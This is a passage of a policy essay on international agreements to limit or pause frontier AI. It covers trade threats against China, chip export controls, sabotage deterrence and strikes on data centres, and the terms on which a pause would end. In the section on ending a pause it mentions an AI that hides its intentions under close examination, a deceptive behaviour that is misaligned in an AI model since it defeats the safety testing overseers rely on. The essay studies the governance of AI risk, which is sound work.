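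The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, provides better evidence. From 1990, it required its parties to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 it also banned exports to them. The parties also stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country that had not joined could be exempt if it showed that it obeyed the limits, so the rules penalised the behaviour the treaty was meant to stop.

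The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the richer parties set up a fund to pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for that help. Every country in the world has now ratified the treaty, and production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

It's hard to separate the effects of the trade bans, the money and the new substitutes. The bans were believable partly because they helped the countries that imposed them. Chemical companies in member states wanted protection from competitors outside the agreement that could still make the old products, so their governments had little reason to back down.

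An AI agreement could copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. The MIRI team proposes that members ban imports of AI services developed outside the agreement, which would also stop careless foreign companies from undercutting companies that pay for safety. The ban would hurt a country that hopes to earn money from AI exports. It would have less effect on free open-weight models, and almost none on a government that wants AI for its own army. The ozone treaty did not face a comparable problem, because no state expected refrigerants to bring it world dominance.

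### The threat to throttle China's trade

In October 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib applied the idea to China, the hardest case. They argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to slow trade with China to get a mutual deal on pacing AI. The threat would come with an offer China could accept, because they assume that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

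alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar premise and adds that the United States would not accept second place either. That leaves two likely futures, a continuing race with perhaps a few rules, or a ceiling on capabilities that is the same for both countries.

History only partly supports the premise. For decades China kept a nuclear arsenal a small fraction of the size of America's, because a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. But it did so by choice and never signed a treaty committing it to stay behind. Whether it could accept second place in AI depends on whether its leaders think a modest lead would let the United States disarm China.

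An equal ceiling would also require a sacrifice from the United States, because American companies would have to wait at the ceiling until Chinese companies reached it. If both countries froze at once instead, China would stay about six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. Even with equal models, the country with more chips could run more copies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that without tighter controls, the United States will have about six or seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027. Beijing would therefore still see China as behind if the ceiling covered only models.

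The size of that gap determines what a trade threat can achieve. Suppose China would lose 3 from an equal limit and 10 from throttled trade. It should accept the limit if it thinks the United States is at least 30% likely to carry out the threat. If the deal left China permanently behind, at a loss of 15, even a certain loss of 10 would not persuade it. So Goldstein and Salib are right that the threat must come with a fair offer.

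China must also believe that trade would stay open if it signed. If it sees a 20% chance that Washington would restrict trade anyway, signing is worthwhile only if it sees at least a 50% chance that Washington would carry out its threat against a refusal. China already doubts American promises. When the Commerce Department restricted access to advanced chips in November, the Chinese foreign ministry said the rule contradicted what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

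Recent American behaviour gives China mixed evidence about whether the threat is real. In April 2025, the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China answered with 125%. Either tariff would have stopped much of the trade between them, and within about five weeks both governments had agreed to sharp cuts. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of that year the administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions because it feared upsetting the truce. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that in December 2025, for example, the administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data.

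A government that let this pass to protect trade would struggle to convince anyone that it would give up trade for an AI deal, especially while its president opposes slowing AI down. The November chip rule, however, came out days before a summit, which suggests that Washington is willing to put trade at risk. Rhodium still expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either tough controls or open trade.

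China can retaliate effectively because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. When it restricted exports in the spring of 2025, Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory for a week. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says China later suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. After the new chip rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). A threat to restrict all trade would presumably bring a stronger response.

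China also has less to lose than it once did. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes how American farmers missed billions of dollars in soybean sales in 2025 while South American suppliers filled Chinese orders. Each round of threats gives China another reason to find other customers and suppliers, which makes later threats less effective.

Throttling would probably also speed up China's drive for self-reliance in chips, which China would pursue anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the drive long predates the restrictions on AI chips, and Chris Miller of Tufts University, cited by Just Security, estimates that China has invested about $53 billion, the equivalent of the entire American CHIPS Act, in nearly every year since 2014. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that American export controls in 2022 "turbocharged" the drive. Speeding it up is still a drawback for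 an agreement, because if China made all its own chips, it would be harder to influence and its chips would be harder to count.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, objects to the whole approach and wants the two governments to keep AI safety out of their economic disputes, writing that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country, and a trade threat would seem to confirm that suspicion. The ozone treaty tied trade to safety without this effect, but a throttle that one rival applies to the other would look very different from the treaty's rules, which negotiators had written into it in advance and which applied equally to every outsider.

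The threat is therefore most likely to work late in a negotiation, when the two sides are close and several large economies have agreed to the same rule for states that stay out. It is unlikely to bring China to the table now. The United States may also need China's consent less urgently than many people think. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who fear China will win if America paces itself are misreading Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. If Vagle is right, the United States has time to try offers before threats.

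### What members could receive

A coalition can offer access to AI itself. A model is software, so its owner can share a copy at almost no cost and keep the original. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) builds on this with a more ambitious plan, in which the United States and China would merge two of their best companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one laboratory and put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and the two countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

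Goldstein and Salib preferred a joint laboratory to a promise to share models, because either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. If the joint laboratory were the best in the world, neither would need to worry about what the other was hiding. But each would still need to know that the other had no better laboratory elsewhere, which is the same verification problem that a pause has. The United States would also give up its lead in models and chips.

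At the time, they called AI disarmament a "nonstarter". They argued that a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, while one that gives up frontier AI loses the cures and wealth the technology might have brought. They supported a pacing deal the next year, which is less of a reversal than it seems because pacing only delays those benefits. The argument still counts against a long pause, during which a coalition would have no new frontier models to share.

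Some draft treaties combine the two ideas. Tolga Bilge's draft, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would ban national projects from training models above 10²³ FLOP and let only a joint international laboratory go further, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Members would then have a source of new models that outsiders lacked.

Access to chips is a more immediate reward. The MIRI team would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and deny outsiders both the chips and the equipment to make them. The chips that run a hospital's software can also train a model, so it matters how members get access. If they only rent time on chips in monitored data centres, the coalition can cut them off when they break the rules, but a government may not want its hospitals to depend on chips that other countries can cut off.

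This offer should appeal most to countries without much computing power. It would appeal less to the United Arab Emirates, which already has computing power, and least to China, whose internet regulator has told companies not to buy Nvidia chips.

The United States already uses AI access as a reward, though for a different purpose. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) describes a leaked State Department draft, seen by Reuters, that would tell dozens of countries they cannot belong to the American AI coalition if they also sign up to China's framework. China, meanwhile, advertises open and shared development. As long as the two powers compete for partners, a small country can take the better offer without accepting any limit on AI development. If they made the same offer together, that country would have no competing offer to accept.

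Security guarantees address a different worry, that a state which holds back will be defenceless against one that doesn't. They have worked between allies. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up secret nuclear weapons work under American pressure because they relied on the United States for protection. Japan or South Korea might accept limits on military AI for the same reason. But security promises can fail. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

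Such a guarantee could not reassure China, because it would come from the country China fears. The nearest substitute is a promise by both countries not to use AI against each other's nuclear forces. That would address the fear directly, but compliance would be very hard to check.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the most familiar exchange of restraint for benefits. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and they accept inspections. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. These five are the states that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

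In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the difficulty of making a bomb. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* is one of several discussions that raise the treaty as a possible model for AI.

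Critics usually complain that the NPT freezes inequality, because five states keep their nuclear weapons indefinitely while the rest promise to do without. More than half a century later, the five still have theirs. Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid". The three most recent conferences to review the treaty, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all ended without agreement. This is weaker evidence for the complaint than it seems, because each one deadlocked over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). But disputes over disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology also continue, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026).

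An AI treaty on the same pattern would be more unequal. A country without nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power stations and radiation therapy, but the AI systems that might be dangerous are often the same ones that are useful. If American and Chinese companies could keep developing frontier models while everyone else had to stop, other countries would fall behind in medicine, industry and defence. The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem because its ceiling applies to everyone, including the two founding states, though they would still start with far more chips and experience.

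The nuclear pattern has an attraction for China, which would be one of the powers that write the rules. Its officials may still be suspicious of the precedent. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), the columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union had slowly built up nuclear cooperation. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

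India's case shows how hard it is to reserve benefits for members. India never joined the NPT, and after its 1974 test the main suppliers of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict its export. In 2008, at Washington's request, the group made an exception that let India buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. In return, India accepted inspections of its civilian plants. But countries that had given up nuclear weapons to gain the same access could see that a large enough outsider might eventually get it anyway. China is a far bigger market than India was, and a coalition that withheld chips or AI services from it would face constant pressure from its own companies to make a similar exception.

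## Restricting and coercing states that stay out

When offers fail to persuade a state to join, a coalition can still try to keep it from building frontier AI. The coalition can withhold chips, impose sanctions, sabotage the state's AI projects and, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. All of these are easier to use against a small state that imports its hardware than against China.

### Why a few countries can withhold chips

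Only a few companies can carry out each step in making an advanced AI chip. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC makes most of them with ASML's machines. These machines produce extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, a technique that ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades turning into a product.

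A country that wants to make its own chips has to master every step of production. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC therefore makes its 7-nanometre chips on older machines, which spoil more chips because they need several passes to draw the finest lines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the more advanced type of machine, which produced the extreme ultraviolet light needed for printing but had not yet made a working chip.

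Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a holdout that can't replace them gradually loses computing power. But this takes years, and a holdout with a large stock could do a lot of training in that time.

### What American controls cover

Since 2022, the United States has required licences to send its most powerful AI chips to China, but it has not applied this policy consistently. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. From January 2026, officials could consider licences for chips of that class case by case.

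In November the administration tightened the controls again when BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Operators can't stay under the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

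The limit equals about 760 H100 chips. At the training speed used earlier, that many chips would take 38 days to reach the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. So American officials are already trying to control computing power on roughly the scale that a strict treaty would require, though for a different purpose. The same rule removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. A coalition that wanted to deny outsiders its models as well as its chips would need a new rule covering model weights.

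### Smuggling, Chinese output and delay

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million H100-class chips, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under three days if they were all in one place. The estimate could be well off because smugglers try to hide the trade. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that American lawmakers are looking into whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore.

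China's own production was much smaller in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. This was the last widely cited figure from American officials, but it is now old, and Kessler had some reason to prefer a low figure because he was defending export controls. The MIRI Technical Governance Team still describes China's progress in replacing foreign suppliers as slow.

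It is unclear how long the controls delay Chinese AI development. If Chinese firms have 6.5 times less computing power than the United States, in line with Rhodium Group's estimate for 2027, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, they would reach that capability about 20 months after the United States. The controls can account for only part of that delay, because American companies would outspend Chinese ones anyway. The measured gap between the two countries' best models is only about six months, perhaps because Chinese developers have copied methods, distilled American models and used smuggled or rented chips. If so, stricter enforcement could restore some of the delay, though more likely months than years.

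### Do controls help or hurt an agreement?

Controls make a pause without China safer, because the coalition can pause for longer if China moves more slowly.

The objection to controls is that they also make an agreement with China less likely. The November rule came out the week of Trump's trip to China, and *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says officials were preparing for a Chinese response. The rule may also make verification harder. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home and use foreign data centres only to run them. A coalition could inspect or cut off a data centre in Malaysia much more easily than one in China.

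An example with invented numbers compares the two effects. Suppose a deal with China would bring ten years of delay and has a 20% chance without controls, so the expected delay is two years. If controls gain one year when there is no deal but cut the chance of a deal to 10%, the expected delay falls slightly, to 1.9 years. If they cut the chance only to 15%, it rises to 2.35 years. Someone who thinks China will never agree to a deal has little reason to worry that controls would make one less likely.

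The coalition could reduce the conflict by giving states a way to end the restrictions. Under the MIRI draft, a state gets access to chips when it joins and accepts monitoring. The American rule, by contrast, depends mainly on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't escape it by promising to train smaller models.

### What the MIRI draft allows

Article XII of the MIRI draft, "Protective Actions", applies to both members and non-members. A member may act when it has credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) in violation of the agreement's limits. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to destroy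 AI hardware.

The article also restricts how members use force. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. It must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

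Scher and colleagues explain that inspections can expose secret violations but can't stop a state that violates the limits openly. They want the threat to deter even a government that wrongly believes superintelligence would benefit it. Treaties usually leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues think stating this one makes it more effective and lets the drafters guard against abuse.

The safeguards are limited because one member can attack on its own judgement, and the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, reviews the attack afterwards. The draft requires a member suspected of a violation to explain itself within five days, which is meant to make other members wait for a ruling. But a non-member hasn't agreed to explain itself or to refrain from retaliating. The evidence must also show that the project is aimed at superintelligence. A company that trained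 a model with ten times the permitted compute could say it was only building a better medical assistant, and members might disagree about whether to believe it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also hold back without signing anything if each expected rivals to sabotage its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain the ability to dominate it, and that it would sabotage the rival's project first, beginning with covert action and cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres.

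*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default. States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear work before, as the Allies did to Nazi Germany's and the United States did to North Korea's through cyberattacks. The threat of sabotage works only if a state can see the rival's project and disable it, and the rival believes that it would.

**Detection.** Hendrycks's example of work that would justify sabotage is fully automated AI research by a large fleet of AI systems. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this point comes very late and that a developer can approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The plan also relies on the threat of sabotage to secure inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

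Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most forecasts automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold.

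The reply works better for power grids, because outages are obvious to everyone. METR could not measure Anthropic's progress precisely even from inside the company, and foreign spies would usually see less. They might detect a huge project but could easily misjudge how close it was to success.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a developer can respond to sabotage by rebuilding a data centre or moving its training elsewhere. MIRI adds that a developer can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

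Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier training needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and fixing it would take time and money away from research. States could also block the chip supply for months or years.

A delay helps a coalition, but it may not deter anyone. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and would lose 10 if sabotage destroyed its project. It would still race unless sabotage had more than a 91% chance of success. If it would instead lose 100, because the attackers would also hit other targets, that threshold would fall to 50%. MIRI worries that a threat strong enough to deter would have to extend beyond AI and could lead to a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

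A threat to attack another country's AI projects works only if that country believes it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might fear nuclear war more than American dominance, which would make its threats against US projects less credible. They cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Governments also regard training AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that view to change as officials understand the danger. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. A government could show that it was serious by starting with small attacks and escalating.

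Delaney estimates the probabilities for a similar argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack the project effectively enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. It would be 15% if each estimate were ten points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher, and even 39% is too low for a coalition to rely on.

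The arrangement also requires each country to leave its projects open to attack. Delaney says its supporters could build data centres far from cities and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security would also help thieves copy a dangerous model. If developers protected their projects well, *Against Racing to AGI* warns, missiles might become the only credible threat left, which would make the standoff much less stable.

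MIRI's remedy is to set the line earlier, at chip production or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. That would suit a coalition with a compute cap, because the coalition would only have to decide whether a holdout was building a very large data centre, which is much easier than judging how good that state's AI researchers had become.

### What international law says

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test requires a need so urgent that there is no time to deliberate. It comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian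 rebels.

Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter and say that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting before an attack. But striking a data centre because it might produce a dangerous system next year would fail the *Caroline* test. Governments could come to accept a broader test for superintelligence, as some American officials wanted for nuclear weapons after 2001, but most have not accepted one. A treaty can't make such a strike lawful either, because the Charter overrides other treaties and a treaty can't bind a state that hasn't joined it.

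The threat itself could be illegal if carrying it out would be. The legal status of cyber sabotage is less clear, since lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. The clearest case of force is a cyberattack that physically destroys equipment.

If the United States and China agreed that a small state was endangering everyone, the Security Council might authorise action, unless Russia, Britain or France vetoed it. If China were the state staying out, it could veto any resolution against itself.

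### The record of strikes on nuclear sites

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent.

| Target | Attack | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | The Security Council condemned the attack, and Iraq expanded its nuclear work in secret |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had not declared | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Iran, around 2010 | Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges | Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium |
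| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and then the United States bombed several sites | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors within two weeks of the American strikes |

The attacks often delayed their targets, but two of them made it harder to see what the target did next. The same happened in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days for obstructing inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded, partly because it wrongly believed Iraq still had forbidden weapons. A coalition that bombed a data centre could likewise lose its inspectors and have to guess what the target was doing.

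Data centres are in some ways easier targets than reactors, because they are large, depend on an outside power supply and contain no radioactive material. However, a developer can keep copies of a trained model in many places, so bombing the data centre after training doesn't destroy the model. The coalition would have to strike during training, when the evidence of danger would be weakest.

### A small holdout and a great power

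None of the countries in the table had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. In 1994 it also considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. The two countries instead made a deal, which later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

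The coalition would rarely need to bomb a small state without nuclear weapons. Such a state has to import its chips, and probably its engineers too, so members could stop most projects by withholding both. If that failed, they could seize a shipment or sabotage one data centre, which would be more limited than bombing. Force would still be dangerous if a nuclear power protected the state.

Russia is a harder case. It has few advanced chips, so denying it more would slow it greatly, but its nuclear weapons make a strike on its territory extremely risky. Russia could also sabotage the coalition's AI. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage other countries' AI, because it has little hope of catching up.

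A strike on China could cause a disaster as bad as the one it was meant to prevent. Suppose that China's project has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that an attack has an even chance of stopping it for good. The attack would remove 7.5 percentage points of risk. If nuclear war would be equally bad, the attack would make sense only if its chance of starting one was below 7.5%. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely enough to justify the decision, and an attack that only delayed the project would remove less risk. The realistic ways to coerce China are therefore chip controls, economic pressure and perhaps covert sabotage.

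### Should the coalition keep pausing?

If the only holdouts are small, the coalition can probably continue its pause for several years. A state with 1,000 H100-class chips would need almost eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, then by the end of the third year the state could reach the same capability with about three and a half months of training. A ban on algorithm research among the members would slow that progress, and at half the rate the same reduction would take six years. The coalition would therefore need to check regularly what a small stock of chips could do.

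If China stays out, the coalition has much less time. A six-month lead allows members to stop development for four months if they want to stay two months ahead. But they could safely stop for only one month if they also allow for a month to restart and for the possibility that their estimate of the lead is two months too high. If China then refused a deal, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the lead allowed. Amodei would slow down but not stop, unless he came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

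Both assume that staying ahead makes the outcome better. If the leading developers can't control superintelligence either, resuming only adds another dangerous project. In the constructed example, where a lone racer has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the coalition should resume only if a race between the two would keep the total risk below 23.5%. Above that, it does better to stay paused even if China wins, and to use the time to slow China down and keep negotiating. Scher and colleagues similarly recognise that leaders might have to weigh the risk from a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

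## How a pause ends and how a party leaves

A coalition that may one day have to resume AI development should settle in advance how it would do so. Governments will hesitate to sign a limit they fear is permanent, especially if they expect AI to bring large benefits. A pause that ended suddenly could also restart the race, with more chips and better methods available than when the pause began. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the end of an agreement has received little attention because early proposals naturally concentrated on the restrictions.

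### Conditions for relaxing the limit

Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the ozone treaties. None of them has a clause that ends it once a goal is met. They mostly specify how long the treaty lasts and how a member can leave. Negotiators of an AI pause would therefore have to write a kind of clause that these treaties lack.

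In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, while some weaker states stay out. The parties raise the cap in steps as they meet certain conditions. A good condition accurately shows whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. It also preserves sovereignty by leaving states room to change their minds, is easy to verify, and has worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these properties in that order and grades seven options against them.

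| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so ending the pause needs everyone's consent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |
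| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

Some of these grades are debatable. Finke rates an absence of incidents as easy to verify, but notes that people may dispute whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents deliberately.

Progress in safety and preparedness is the only condition graded high for accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to define enough progress. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four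 months' notice.

The deadline is the weak point, because a party that wanted to restart could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend the pause. The pause would then end without anyone having shown that development was safe. Finke suggests that approval from some signatories might be enough. But the United States and China would probably both insist that their own approval be required, so each would keep its veto.

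### Who decides, and who could block

The treaty's rules for ending determine whether the pause continues when the parties disagree. If the treaty has a fixed end date, the pause ends then unless every party agrees to extend it. States know how long they are committing to pause, but the date does not depend on the level of danger, and companies can spend the last year preparing to restart. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries agreed to extend it in 2021, days before it would have run out, and the treaty expired in 2026.

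Negotiators would also have to agree on the length of the pause before they had learned anything from it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for one lasting decades. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people already alive, many of whom could die during a long delay. In many of its models, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

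If a pause ends only when an AI system passes a safety test, the experts who judge the test can prolong the pause by demanding too much. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that developers may be unable for decades, or even centuries, to prove a system safe, because the main worry is an AI that hides its intentions under close examination. A lenient test can end the pause before systems are safe. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to produce harmful output in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

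The treaty must also specify which developers may resume work when one of them passes the test. If only the developer that passed could resume, an American company might restart while Chinese companies had to wait. China would probably want the parties to share their safety methods first.

If the parties vote on when a pause ends, the voting rule determines who can block the decision. Unanimity gives every member a veto, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept majority rule, which would let 190 other states decide when they could resume. In 1995, 25 years after the NPT took effect, its members had to choose whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. They made it permanent, and states without nuclear weapons lost the bargaining power that another deadline would have given them.

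An indefinite limit that is subject to review stays in force until someone changes it. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council holds a review conference every three years and can change the agreement by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the Council's only members, either can block the end of the pause. This protects against a hasty restart, but a country that expected to lose a renewed AI race could keep the limit in place after the danger had passed.

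### The build-up of chips and algorithms

Researchers use the term "overhang" for the unused capacity that accumulates during a pause. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and then ends suddenly. A developer with 100,000 chips could complete a run a hundred times larger than the cap within a month, even if nobody had made a new chip during the pause.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about 2.2-fold each year. The table combines that rate with a threefold annual improvement in algorithms over a five-year pause. At half pace, five years bring as much growth as two and a half years at the full rate.

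| During the pause | Growth in computing power | Improvement in algorithms | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue at their present pace | 52 times | 243 times | About 12,500 times |
| Both slow to half pace | 7 times | 16 times | About 110 times |
| Computing power stays constant, algorithms improve at half pace | None | 16 times | 16 times |

Under a compute cap, some of the improvement would show up during the pause, because developers could use better algorithms in the smaller training runs that the cap allowed.

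A sudden jump in AI capability would leave researchers little time to study each new level. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that one or a few AI systems could suddenly gain immense power. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that a jump could use up the time just before AI becomes very dangerous, when safety work is most valuable. Such a jump could follow an expiry date, a court ruling or a government's alarm at a rival's progress.

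History offers little support for this worry. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress that found only one partial example. That example was the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars, and the record rose extremely fast for two years.

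The post suggests several reasons such jumps are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with stricter rules than existed before the ban, as happened with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Investors and students also move to other fields, and suppliers lose customers. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* similarly argues that a pause would slow many inputs at once. A comment on the post replies that three new generations of chips could appear during a three-year pause and let the same investment buy 64 times as much computing power. That assumes chipmakers would keep improving AI chips as fast as they did before the pause, which is doubtful, though people would still buy chips to run existing models.

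Readers of the historical survey proposed a closer comparison, the American navy's rapid growth after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s ended. But the Second World War explains much of that growth, and the survey's author found no tonnage figures accurate to within a factor of two.

The lack of sudden jumps in the historical evidence is reassuring about a pause that ends calmly. But if the pause collapsed because governments suspected each other of cheating, they might pay for a rapid restart even if private investors had lost interest. The evidence also won't reassure a state that fears a permanent limit, since one reason for the lack of jumps is that temporary bans tend to last.

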